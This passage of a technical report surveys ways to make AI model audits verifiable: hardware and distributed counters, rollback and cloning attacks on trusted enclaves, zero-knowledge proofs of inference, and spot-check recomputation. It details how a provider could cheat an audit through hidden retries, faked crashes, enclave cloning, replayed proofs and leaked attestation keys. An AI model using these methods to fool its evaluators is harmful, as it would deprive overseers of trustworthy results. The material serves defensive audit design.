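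The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the model always refuses some requests and always answers others, its score varies less, so repetition helps less, and it doesn't help at all if the model is fully deterministic.

### Raising the counter before the test

A counter exposes hidden attempts only if the program raises it at the right moment. The safe order is:

1. The program asks for an attempt number. The counter goes from $n$ to $n+1$ and returns the new value.
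2. The verifier sees the new value and only then reveals the challenge, for example the questions or the seed for the model's random sampling.
3. The program runs the test.
4. The program signs the result together with the nonce and $n+1$.

Other orders let the provider stop the machine at a point that leaves no trace:

| Order | What the provider can do | What the verifier can see |
|---|---|---|
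| Raise, reveal, run, sign | Abandon an attempt after learning the questions | A missing number |
| Reveal, raise, run, sign | Try the questions on a private copy of the model first | Nothing |
| Reveal, run, raise, sign | Abandon a run that seems to be going badly | Nothing |
| Reveal, run, sign, raise | Obtain several results with the same number and show one | Nothing |

The provider isn't supposed to see the score inside the TEE, but it may be able to guess it from how long the run takes. A refusal is usually shorter than a full answer, so an unusually long run suggests that the model has complied with many requests.

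Even with the safe order, the verifier has to decide how to treat a crash. If the machine fails between steps 1 and 2, the provider has learned nothing about the questions, and the verifier can issue another number without risk. After step 2, a provider can pass off an abandoned run as a crash, so every crash the auditor forgives may give the provider an extra attempt. For the model above, a provider that can recognise a bad run has a 36% chance of passing if the auditor forgives one crash and 49% if it forgives two.

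A program that saves its progress must also choose whether to raise the counter before or after each save. The program usually stores the counter value $v$ in the sealed file and loads the file only if $v$ equals the counter's current value $c$. If it raises the counter first, a crash before the save leaves its latest file with $v = c - 1$. The program then rejects that file and can't continue. If it saves first, it has to accept a file with $v = c + 1$ after a crash. The provider can exploit this by repeatedly causing the crash on purpose, collecting different files with that value, and continuing from the one it likes best. Briongos and colleagues describe raising the counter first as the standard practice, which protects against restored files but sometimes loses a run.

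### Counters in TPMs and early SGX

The simplest place for the counter is a chip inside the machine. TPMs have monotonic counters. Some processors with Intel SGX also had them, through the management engine, a small separate processor in Intel's chipsets. Relying on either counter means trusting that the operator can't reset or replace the chip's memory.

These counters are slow. Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, measured an average of 60 milliseconds to increment an SGX counter on Windows and cited an earlier measurement of about 95 milliseconds. SGX on Linux didn't support the counter at the time, so they simulated it with a 60-millisecond delay, and their test program completed about 12 operations a second. *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting stored data, repeats figures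 from another team's tests: 80 to 250 milliseconds to increment the counter, 60 to 140 milliseconds to read it, and about 1.05 million writes before it wears out. It describes TPM counters as similarly slow and short-lived.

These limits don't matter for whole audits. A quarter of a second is negligible in a six-hour run, and at four runs a day the counter would last about 700 years. But a provider that raised the counter for every signed answer, at 12 answers a second, would wear it out in about a day.

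One remedy is to use the slow counter rarely. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a service that records the latest version of every program's files and uses the SGX counter to protect only its own state. The paper reports that counters kept in such files are five orders of magnitude faster than the hardware counter. In the service's strict mode, an attacker still has to roll back the hardware counter to restore an old file.

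A weakness that matters more in an audit is that hardware counters can be replaced. According to *SvTPM* (2019), SGX has no command for lowering a counter, but a program can destroy one and create another, which gets a new identifier. A program that starts with an empty disk also has no record of an earlier counter, so it will create a new one. The verifier therefore has to know which counter identifier to expect, or the provider could present every attempt as the first.

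The counter also stays behind when a program moves to another machine, as cloud programs often do. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a workaround in which the old machine sends its count to the new one as an offset. The new machine's counter starts at zero, and the program adds the offset to it.

The largest obstacle is the availability of hardware counters. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Intel has dropped SGX from recent desktop processors and kept it on servers, but SGX programs in the cloud have no hardware counter.

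### Memoir's history summary

Memoir, which Parno, Lorch and colleagues published in 2011, solves the problem of the program that rejects its own latest file. It replaces the number with a hash of everything the program has processed so far. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th request, the history summary is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ x_i)$$

A TPM's protected memory holds the latest summary, and the saved state contains a copy. For each request, the program goes through these steps:

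1. It loads the saved state and checks that the summary inside equals the one in protected memory.
2. It computes $h_i$ from the new request and writes it to protected memory.
3. It processes the request, saves the new state together with $h_i$, and releases the output.

If the machine crashes between steps 2 and 3, the saved state contains $h_{i-1}$ and the protected memory contains $h_i$. The operator then supplies $x_i$ again. The program computes $H(h_{i-1}, x_i)$, checks that it equals the protected value, and processes the same request a second time. The program rejects any other request because its hash doesn't match, so the operator can recover from the crash but can't use it to run a different request.

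A run repeated after a crash has to produce the same output, or the operator could keep crashing the machine until a run gave a favorable answer. Memoir programs therefore take their random numbers from a secret seed in the saved state. An audit program can do the same and derive the randomness for the model's sampling from the verifier's challenge. If a single run has a 0.2 chance of passing, ten restored runs then give identical scores and the chance stays at 0.2. The protection is weaker on GPUs, where small numerical differences can still change some answers.

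In its basic form, Memoir must write to the TPM's permanent memory on every request, which is slow and wears the memory out. A faster variant keeps the summary in one of the TPM's volatile registers and writes it to permanent memory only when the machine shuts down. The machine therefore needs enough backup power to finish that write if the electricity fails.

### Counters held by other machines

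Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *ROTE*, start from the observation that one machine alone can't prevent rollback efficiently, but several can help one another. Each machine runs a small enclave that remembers the others' counters:

1. The program asks the enclave on its own machine to raise the counter.
2. That enclave sends the new value to the enclaves on the other machines, which store it and confirm.
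3. Once enough of them have confirmed, the program saves its state with the new value.
4. After a restart, the program's machine asks the others for the latest value and rejects any file with a lower one.

How many confirmations are enough depends on how many helpers might fail. Suppose $f$ helpers may lie and $u$ may be unreachable. With $n$ helpers and $q$ confirmations, any two groups of $q$ have at least $2q - n$ members in common. At least one member of that overlap has to be honest, so that it can pass on the latest value. This works with

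$$n = f + 2u + 1, \qquad q = f + u + 1, \qquad 2q - n = f + 1$$

With one liar and one unreachable machine, the group needs four helpers and three confirmations.

Matetic and colleagues claim that an attacker can violate integrity under ROTE only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. They also report much better performance than with counters stored on a local memory chip, since incrementing a ROTE counter requires network messages instead of a slow write to the chip. ROTE keeps its counters in the machines' working memory, and *Trust Management as a Service* notes that this protection is considered less robust than a hardware counter's.

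In an audit, the guarantee depends on who owns the machines. A provider that runs all four helpers can switch them all off and restart the count from zero, so the helpers have to belong to parties that wouldn't do this together, such as the auditor, a regulator and a rival provider. Briongos and colleagues point out that an attacker could also split the group into two during setup, each with its own count, and that ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this.

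Nimble (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) offers a similar service to programs in cloud TEEs. It keeps append-only ledgers in ordinary, untrusted storage, while small TEE programs called endorsers store only the position and hash of each ledger's last entry. To save its state, a program appends a hash of that state at the next position, and a majority of endorsers sign the new entry. After a restart, the program sends a nonce and requests the latest entry, and the endorsers sign the answer together with the nonce. The operator can replace failed endorsers, but the old ones must transfer their positions in a way that others can check.

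Using Nimble requires trusting the endorsers' short program and the hardware that runs a majority of the endorsers. Each save also requires a round trip to the service. Nimble is useful for audits because each append specifies the expected position of the new entry, so if two copies of a program both try to write entry 43, only one succeeds.

Unlike these designs, which all require changes to the program, *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) protects the whole disk of a virtual machine, so it works with existing software. Its reported slowdown is at most 19%, with one exception. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, object that earlier systems treat every restoration as an attack, even though operators sometimes have good reasons to restore an old state, for instance after data corruption. Their framework, Rebound, allows a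 restoration if a policy authorises it. An audit policy could allow one after a crash and count it as a new attempt.

### Copies that run side by side

A counter that detects restored files doesn't necessarily detect copies. If ten copies of the audit program start from the latest file, the file's value matches the counter for all ten, so each copy passes the check, runs the test and signs a result as the same attempt.

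Briongos and colleagues looked for this weakness in 72 published SGX applications and found it in 14. Three of the 14 used a monotonic counter and were safe from restored files. Another seven had no saved files to restore but were still vulnerable to copying. Databases were the most affected, with 9 of 14 vulnerable, because an operator can show two customers different versions of the same data.

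None of the seven machine learning applications in the survey was vulnerable, but this is weak evidence about audits. The survey counts a copy as an attack only if it lets someone exploit the program's state, and most programs that only run a model have no state worth exploiting. In an audit, an extra copy does harm even without such state, because it allows another attempt.

Even a program that raises the counter for every operation can fail. Briongos and colleagues demonstrated this on BI-SGX, a service that lets researchers compute on private data. Other researchers had proposed a repair in which the program raises a counter for each new data item, reads the value, and seals the item with that value as its index. The attack on the repaired version goes as follows:

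1. The operator starts two copies of the program and gives each a different item. The counter stands at 41.
2. The first copy raises the counter to 42, and the operator pauses it before it can read the value.
3. The second copy raises the counter to 43.
4. Both copies now read 43, and each seals its own item under index 43.

When a researcher asks for item 43, the operator can choose which copy's version to supply. In an audit, the two copies would each sign a different score as attempt 43, and the missing number 42 would look like a crash.

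To fix this, the program can check and raise the counter in one uninterruptible step. It requests an increase from 42 to 43 that takes effect only if the counter is still at 42, and it continues only if the request succeeds. If a copy starts from the same file a moment later, its request fails. The program must do this when it loads a file as well as when it saves one. This means a crash just after loading ends the run, unless the program can recover the way Memoir does.

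CloneBuster, a tool by Briongos and colleagues, instead detects running copies directly, using the processor's cache, a small fast memory that all programs on the chip share. Each copy fills the same part of the cache with its own data and measures how quickly it can read that data back. If another copy is running, the two push out each other's data, and the reads slow down in a recognisable pattern. The tool reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed copies and false alarms) of up to 0.999 and slowed programs by at most 4%. It needs no outside party and works even if the operating system is malicious.

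CloneBuster detects only copies that run at the same time on the same machine, so Briongos and colleagues recommend combining it with a counter. Proof of Luck, one of the surveyed programs, prevents copies on its machine by reserving every hardware counter when it starts, which leaves none for a second copy or for anyone else's program. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) uses leases, which are permissions to run that expire, to limit the number of copies. A service that grants one lease at a time can also prevent copies from running at the same time on different machines, provided the program stops when its lease expires.

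### A verifier that remembers the last value

Security keys and other devices for logging in to websites use a simpler method. Under WebAuthn, the web standard for such logins, a device can keep a signature counter and include its value in every login. The website stores the last value and checks that the next one is higher. Suppose a thief copies a key whose counter stands at 41. The thief logs in with 42, and the website stores 42. When the owner logs in, the original key also sends 42, which isn't higher. The standard treats this as a warning that the key may have been copied and leaves the response to the website. Many devices don't keep a count and always send zero.

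The method works because the thief and the owner both keep using the website and don't coordinate. In an audit, however, one provider controls all the copies. It can make ten copies of the run when the counter is at 41, run the test on each, show the verifier the best result with the counter at 42, and delete the rest. The verifier sees 41 followed by 42, as expected, and has no reason to suspect copying.

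A verifier can remember more than a number. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AccretionLink*, describe an audit program for an Android phone that tests how much a language model can infer about people when someone selects which of their genuine posts it sees. Each audit record $R_i$ goes into a chain of hashes, and the phone signs a checkpoint with the number of records $n$, the time $t$ and the last hash:

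$$h_i = H(R_i,\ h_{i-1}), \qquad \text{Sign}_{sk}(n,\ t,\ h_{n-1})$$

A verifier that saved the count $n_0$ and last hash from an earlier checkpoint accepts a new checkpoint with count $n$ only if $n \ge n_0$ and the first $n_0$ records still produce the saved hash. Alpay and Alpay prove that anyone who passes this check with an altered or shortened history must have forged a signature, found two inputs with the same hash, or tampered with the verifier's own record. Checking the count alone would not detect a history of the right length with different contents.

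The protection ends at the last checkpoint the verifier has seen. If the verifier holds a checkpoint of three records and the phone has since added five more, the phone's owner can restore the state from just after record 3 and produce five different records. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their program has no hardware counter, and that restoring its file and its internal state together falls outside the guarantee. The program's built-in verification also doesn't check against an earlier checkpoint, so only an outside verifier who has kept one can run that check.

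In the system by Brandenburger and colleagues, the clients of a service jointly track its history, so they can eventually detect a server that goes back to an old state or shows different clients different histories. The system was 96 to 2,063 times faster than the simulated hardware counter when the server handled requests in batches. However, it doesn't expose an attack immediately, as the hardware counter does, and it requires the clients to trust one another.

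### Who keeps the counter when the provider owns the machine

A counter in the provider's machine counts only the attempts on that machine. A provider with a hundred servers has a hundred counters, and it need not show the verifier more than one. The count has to cover every attempt by one provider on one test, across all its machines, so someone outside the provider has to keep it.

The simplest choice is the verifier, which already issues the nonce. It can issue the attempt number $j$ at the same time, record it before it reveals the test, and require both values in the result:

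$$\text{Sign}_{\text{TEE}}(r,\ j,\ H(M),\ H(C),\ H(D),\ R)$$

The number alone doesn't stop the provider from copying the program after the attempt has started, since every copy would contain the same $j$. The audit program should therefore never write its private key or its progress to disk. Schnabl and colleagues already run each user's session in a new enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage, although their aim is to keep one user's prompts from leaking into another's session. The provider then has nothing to restore or copy, provided the TEE prevents live cloning. A TEE that lets the operator save and reload a running virtual machine, including its memory, doesn't prevent it.

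A provider then loses the whole run if the machine crashes. If a machine fails once a month on average, a six-hour run has about a 0.8% chance of being interrupted. An auditor who counts every interrupted run as a failed attempt would therefore fail honest providers on about one run in 120. This strict rule does much less harm than forgiving even one crash, and the auditor can soften it by letting the provider retake the test, with both attempts on the record.

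Only those who trust the verifier can rely on its count, unless the verifier logs each number when issuing it, as it does with start statements in the repaired protocol.

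## Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results

Every method described so far relies on a signature, so the verifier has to trust whoever controls the signing key. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust. The provider commits to its model, then proves that the committed model gets a specific result on specific data, without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof with public information. Even a provider that owns every machine and every key can't feasibly produce a valid proof of a false result.

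The statement combines public values, which the verifier sees, with private ones, which only the provider knows:

$$\text{public: } c_M,\ C,\ D,\ R \qquad\qquad \text{private: } M,\ \rho$$

The proof shows that the provider knows a model $M$ and a random number $\rho$ for which

$$c_M = \text{Commit}(M; \rho) \quad \text{and} \quad R = \text{Score}_C(M, D)$$

where $\text{Score}_C$ is the result that the test code $C$ computes. A TEE's certificate has almost the same fields, but the verifier believes them because a chip signed them.

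### From evaluation to certificate

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, wanted outsiders to be able to check a company's benchmark claims while the weights stay private. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check, and consists of a single message. Their system uses ezkl, a toolkit that some of them develop, and works in four steps:

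1. The toolkit converts the model into a circuit, a list of arithmetic conditions that the model's calculations must satisfy. It also generates a proving key for the provider and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The provider chooses a test set and runs the model on it in the ordinary way.
3. For each input $x_i$, the provider proves that the model with hash $H(M)$ gives the output $M(x_i)$. The weights are a private input to the proof, while $x_i$, the output and the hash are public.
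4. The provider packages the proofs as a certificate.

The simplest option is to publish all the proofs together. A reader checks each one, confirms that they all contain the same hash, and compares the outputs with the correct labels. This reveals every output, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. But outsiders can also use the outputs to look for problems that an average conceals, such as a face recognition model that works less well for some groups. Alternatively, the provider can make one more proof, which shows that all the others are valid and that the score follows from them. Readers then see only $R$, and someone has to audit the scoring code.

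This proof system uses no signing key, but anyone who knew the random values used to generate its public parameters could forge proofs. Many people therefore contribute to generating the parameters, which are secure as long as at least one contributor destroys their share. Some newer systems build their commitments from hash functions and have no such secret.

### Checking an answer after the audit

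A customer who received the answer $y^*$ to a question $x^*$ can later challenge the provider to prove that the model with the certified hash gives $y^*$ for $x^*$. The provider only has to save the inputs and outputs when it answers, which adds almost no overhead, and can generate the computationally intensive proof later if someone asks for it. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove".

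If a provider answered with version 2, it fails the challenge unless version 1 gives the same answer. Suppose that a share $s$ of its answers are ones the certified model wouldn't have given. Then $k$ random challenges expose at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

For $s = 10\%$, 44 challenges raise the probability to 99%. The customer also needs evidence, such as a signed receipt, that the provider gave the answer $y^*$. Otherwise, the provider can deny it.

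South and colleagues acknowledge that the later proof shows only that the provider has a model that can produce $y^*$ from $x^*$, not that this model served the customer. Two versions of a model will often give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, so a successful challenge to that answer is weak evidence of which version served the customer.

### What the proofs cost

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds to prove one output of a classifier with 3,600 parameters. For nanoGPT, a small language model with 250,000 parameters, they needed 2,781 seconds per token and a 219-gigabyte proving key. At that rate, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with one token per answer, would have taken 32 days on one machine.

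Systems designed for language models have since become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported performance figures for several, including zkLLM, which proves one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a prompt, and zkGPT, which runs on an ordinary processor. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a faster prover that runs on a single GPU. FlashProve, which Anthropic released on November 2, 2026, handles the largest model in the table. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100.

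| System | Model | Reported proving time | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s for one token | 2,781 |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 21.8 s for about 32 tokens | 0.68 |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 |
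| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active per token | 9.3 s per 1,024 tokens | 0.009 |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures aren't directly comparable, because the hardware, security levels and number formats differ. The per-token figures for the later systems also include prompt tokens. Even so, the improvement since 2024 is several orders of magnitude. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

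By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens, which suits multiple-choice tests. For 1,000 questions of the maximum length, proving takes 2.6 hours on one H100, after the provider spends 39 minutes on a one-time commitment to the weights. The 1,000 proofs total about 19 gigabytes, and checking them sequentially on one processor thread takes almost six hours. zkLLM's proofs are much smaller. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one at 183 kilobytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

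FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Ansari wrote in September 2026 that this kind of overhead blocks production use for the largest models, and that still seems right if every reply needs a proof. But an occasional audit of 1,000 questions is feasible.

Sable proves a whole reply, including the random sampling, for about 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

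Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, but providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic. On a standard text set, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Unless the provider also serves the integer version, the certificate describes a slightly different model from the one customers use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs about the floating-point computation itself that check only random samples of it.

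FlashProve's commitment to the weights lasts for about 16 million requests, and then the provider has to make a new one. The new commitment contains fresh randomness, so its value changes even if the weights don't, and a customer who compares it with the audit certificate will see a mismatch. The provider would have to prove that both commitments contain the same model, or repeat the audit.

The verifier also has to trust the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. According to Help Net Security, the fast verifier and the Lean verifier agreed on every test proof. A bug could still cause a false statement to be accepted, but the code is public, so outsiders can look for bugs.

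### Why a proof can be replayed

According to Solberg, one advantage of cryptographic proofs is that anyone can check them at any later time. This suits a claim about a result, but a verifier who asks for a new run in June would also accept a proof from March. A nonce prevents this if it is put in the right place.

Most of these proofs are based on an exchange of messages. The provider commits to some values, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the provider gives an answer that depends on the challenge. Suppose the provider claims that two polynomials of degree at most $d$ are equal. The verifier picks a random point $z$ out of $p$ possible values and compares the polynomials there. Different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than $d$ points, so

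$$\Pr[\text{a false claim passes}] \le \frac{d}{p}$$

Sable draws such challenges from about $2^{124}$ possible points, so for $d = 3$ the chance is below 1 in $10^{36}$. But a provider that knew $z$ in advance could choose two different polynomials that agree at $z$, so it has to commit to the polynomials before it learns $z$.

A published certificate has no verifier on hand to send challenges. The Fiat-Shamir method replaces the verifier with a hash function. If $X$ is the public statement and $m_1, \ldots, m_i$ are the provider's messages so far, the next challenge is

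$$z_i = H(X,\ m_1,\ \ldots,\ m_i)$$

The provider can't know $z_i$ before it fixes those messages. But it can try many different messages until it gets a favourable challenge, so designers have to allow for repeated attempts. One of Song's settings limits a cheating provider's chance of success to $2^{-40}$, even after $2^{64}$ attempts.

A verifier who wants a new proof sends a nonce $r$, and the provider adds it to the public statement or directly to the hash:

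$$X' = (c_M,\ C,\ D,\ R,\ r) \qquad \text{or} \qquad z_i = H(r,\ X,\ m_1,\ \ldots,\ m_i)$$

The effect is the same if the hash covers the whole statement, including the nonce. A different nonce then gives different challenges, so an old proof no longer passes. Writing the nonce next to the proof would not work, because the provider could replace it without changing the proof. Song's statement includes one nonce from the customer and one from the provider.

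### A new proof of an old result

The verifier's nonce shows only that the proof is new, because the provider can save the outputs and intermediate values of an old run and use them to make a proof with that nonce. The benchmark score that a TEE signed days after the run had the same problem.

Song states that such a proof shows possession of a valid record of the computation, not which GPU produced it. The verifier also can't use a short deadline to detect reuse of an old run. Proving takes far longer than running the model, so any deadline that leaves time for the proof also leaves time for a new run.

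The computation itself has to depend on the nonce to rule out an old run. Sable derives the seed for the model's random sampling from the customer's nonce, so answers the provider sampled earlier with another seed will generally not match the new statement.

Such a seed also makes hidden attempts pointless, as it does in a TEE. Sable's exact integer arithmetic avoids the small numerical differences that weaken this protection on GPUs. The protection works only if the verifier alone chooses the seed. Song's design doesn't guarantee protection against a provider that tries many values of its own nonce to influence the sampling.

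If the model always chooses the most likely token, the seed has no effect. In that case, the test questions have to be new.

### Proofs that convince only one verifier

A verifier can also send the challenges itself, as in the original exchange. The answers convince the verifier because it knows that it chose $z$ after the provider committed. Someone who reads the transcript later can't know this, because the provider and the verifier could have agreed on $z$ beforehand and staged the exchange.

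Under the definition of zero knowledge in *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), a program that knows only the public statement must be able to generate transcripts that nobody can distinguish from real ones. If such a program can write a transcript without access to the model, the transcript isn't evidence for anyone who didn't witness the exchange.

The provider therefore can't use one verifier's transcript to convince another, and neither verifier has to keep a list of used nonces. But the provider has to be online and repeat the compute-heavy proving for every verifier. An auditor who wants to convince a regulator can only sign a report about the exchange, and the regulator has to trust the auditor's key. The live challenges also don't show when the provider ran the model, because it can answer them from saved values.

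### Committing before the test exists

A valid proof of an evaluation result has little value if the test is poor. *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, found that a certificate based on a fixed audit data set may not reflect how the model behaves in deployment. South and colleagues had already acknowledged that a provider could train a model to do well on a known benchmark and then serve that same model.

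The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is to test on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. An audit can achieve this through the order of its steps:

1. The provider commits to its model and sends $c_M$ to the verifier. If the certificate also makes a claim about the training data, the provider commits to that data too.
2. The verifier records $c_M$, draws $n$ test items at random, and sends them with a nonce.
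3. The provider runs the model on the items and proves the score for the model in $c_M$.
4. The verifier checks the proof and doesn't use those items again.

The provider commits to the model before the verifier draws the items, so it can't adapt the model to them. The draw also ensures that the run is fresh, as random selection from a secret pool does.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that fits this procedure. Its public inputs are the model's architecture, the objective, the evaluation texts, a commitment to the weights, and the claimed score. Xia and colleagues report that proving took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and one 512-token text, although this time covers only some of the model's operations.

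### How many items to draw

Suppose the model would answer a share $\mu$ of all possible test items correctly, and it answers a share $R$ of the $n$ drawn items correctly. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr[\,|R - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\,] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep this chance below $\delta$, the verifier needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

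For an error of 0.05 at 99% confidence, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so $n \ge 5.298 / 0.005$, which rounds up to 1,060 items. This number doesn't depend on the size of the model or the total number of items.

An error of five percentage points is too large for some tests. If the model refuses 96% of 1,060 dangerous requests, the bound only places the true rate between 91% and 100%. Reducing the error to one point requires 26,492 items. At FlashProve's speed, with one full window per item, this increases the proving time on one GPU from 2.7 hours to almost three days. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every $\mu$, so it is loose near 0% and 100%. If the true rate is 96%, the score on 1,060 items has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so a bound specific to rates near 0% or 100% would allow a smaller sample.

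The formula assumes one model. A provider could commit to several models, take the same test with each, and show only the best result. To cover $k$ models at once, the verifier needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ten models, this gives 1,521 items instead of 1,060. The same formula applies to ten attempts by one model, each on a new random selection. The verifier needs an upper limit for $k$, and the simplest way to get one is to accept only one commitment per test.

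The calculation also shows why the provider has to commit to the weights before seeing the items. Otherwise, $k$ would have to count every model the provider might have chosen. With 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, there are $2^{128\ \text{billion}}$ possible models, and the formula would require about 18 trillion items.

Even with the right order and sample size, the score applies only to the collection the verifier drew from. If customers ask different kinds of questions, $\mu$ isn't the rate they will experience. Later readers of the certificate also have to trust the verifier's account of the order, because the verifier could have given the provider the items before the provider committed. A public source of randomness would let outsiders check the draw themselves.

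## When the provider holds the signing key

The cheapest certificate is one that the provider signs with its own key, and a nonce adds little to it. Suppose the provider holds the private key $sk$ and controls the machine that runs the model. The verifier sends a nonce $r$ at $t_0$. An honest provider runs the test, obtains the score $R$, and replies with

$$\text{Sign}_{sk}(r,\ H(M),\ H(C),\ H(D),\ R)$$

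A dishonest provider can produce such a reply without running anything. It has $r$ from the verifier, it knows the three hashes, and it can write any number in place of $R$, because the signing algorithm accepts every message. If the invented score equals the true one, the reply contains the same message as an honest reply, so any check that accepts one also accepts the other. If the scores differ, the verifier still can't tell, because it doesn't know the true score. The signature and nonce show only that someone who holds $sk$ was online after $t_0$.

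A counter value in the message limits what the provider can claim only if someone else keeps the counter. Otherwise, the provider can write whatever value it wants.

This argument assumes that the provider can write the whole message without running the model. It fails if the reply must contain something only the run can produce.

### What the signature is still good for

A provider that has signed a score can't later deny having claimed it. Suppose a regulator has a signed statement that version 1 scored 96%, and a court later gives the regulator access to the weights. If the test is deterministic and a rerun gives 71%, the regulator can prove to anyone that the provider made a false claim. If the provider had only published the score on an unsigned web page, it could say that someone had misquoted it.

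Signatures also expose contradictions. If the provider sends one customer a signed score of 96% for attempt 7 and sends another customer a signed score of 91% for the same attempt, at least one score is false. The customers can discover this without access to the model, but only if they compare their files. Each file must also identify the run, because two different scores for the same model and test can both be true if the model samples its answers at random.

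A provider may explain such a contradiction by saying that someone stole its key. A contract can make the provider responsible for every signature made before it reports a theft.

### Hardware keys that leak

In 2025, researchers published hardware attacks that use physical access to a server to extract its TEE's attestation signing keys. A provider with such a key can forge attestations, so a hardware-signed certificate can become as weak as one the provider signs itself. According to SC Media, the stolen keys could also undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's GPUs.

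The manufacturers don't regard this as a flaw they have to fix. In response to two of the attacks, Intel said that its memory encryption offers no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access, and that it didn't plan to list the problem in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It also said that a setting on newer server processors gives extra protection against one of the two. Intel kept this position in its October notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), after researchers extended the other attack to newer processors. AMD also announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

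A provider that runs models in its own data centre has physical access to every server, so audits normally involve the case that the manufacturers exclude. Intel advises parties that rely on attestations to find out how well the machines are physically protected, and notes that owners can identify their machines through platform certificates. This helps if the certificate identifies an independent hosting company as the owner, but the verifier still has to trust the provider if the provider owns the machines.

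### Making the provider compute

A better challenge requires more than the provider's signature. New questions or a new sampling seed call for fresh answers, but the provider could produce those with any model. To tie the answers to the model in the certificate, someone with access to that model's weights has to repeat at least part of the computation.

Repeating the whole run would double the computation, so the verifier checks a sample. The provider first commits to all the run's intermediate values, and the verifier then picks which parts to recompute. Because the provider doesn't know the selection in advance, it risks being caught if it computes any part dishonestly.

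As Song points out, most recomputation methods need the weights, the full text the model processed and the sampling seed, none of which a customer of a closed model has. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Trusting What You Cannot See* by running the recomputation in a TEE on the provider's side. Their system, AFTUNE, covers both fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a customer's data) and the answers the model gives afterwards. The main computation runs on ordinary GPUs, and only the checks need a TEE.

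### How AFTUNE checks a run

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. AFTUNE groups neighbouring layers into blocks, for example of four layers each. The check of a single answer goes as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights before it signs a contract with the customer.
2. While the model answers, the provider saves the values that pass from one block to the next and hashes them.
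3. It sends the hashes to the verifier, possibly with its signature, and keeps the values themselves in storage.
4. The verifier picks one or more blocks.
5. The TEE loads the weights of a chosen block together with its saved input and output, and compares all of them with the hashes.
6. The TEE runs the block on the saved input $x$ and obtains $\hat{y}$. It accepts the saved output $y$ if the relative difference is within a tolerance $\tau$:

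$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} \le \tau$$

7. The TEE tells the verifier whether the block passed. The weights never leave it.

The provider's own signature is useful here because it prevents the provider from replacing the hashes after learning which blocks the verifier has picked.

For training, AFTUNE divides the run into blocks by layer and by training step, so a block might cover layers 1 to 4 during steps 1 to 8. The provider also saves the gradients, which the training program uses to change the weights, and it saves the weights at the start and end of each group of steps. The TEE then repeats the block's training and compares the results.

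Jin and colleagues justify relying on hashes that the provider computed by noting that each block's input is also the previous block's output, so the provider can't choose the hashes independently of one another. The chain starts from the published hash of the model and the customer's own input, neither of which the provider can change afterwards. If the provider falsifies one block and nobody checks it, the false output becomes the committed input of the next block. The checks on other blocks remain valid, but only relative to that false value.

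The verifier still has to trust the TEE. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on it from their scope, and their experiments used an Intel Xeon Gold 5520+, which belongs to one of the processor generations in Intel's October notice. A provider that has extracted the attestation key could sign "passed" for every block. An independent hosting company could run the TEE instead, but the provider would have to send it the encrypted weights of the blocks the verifier selects.

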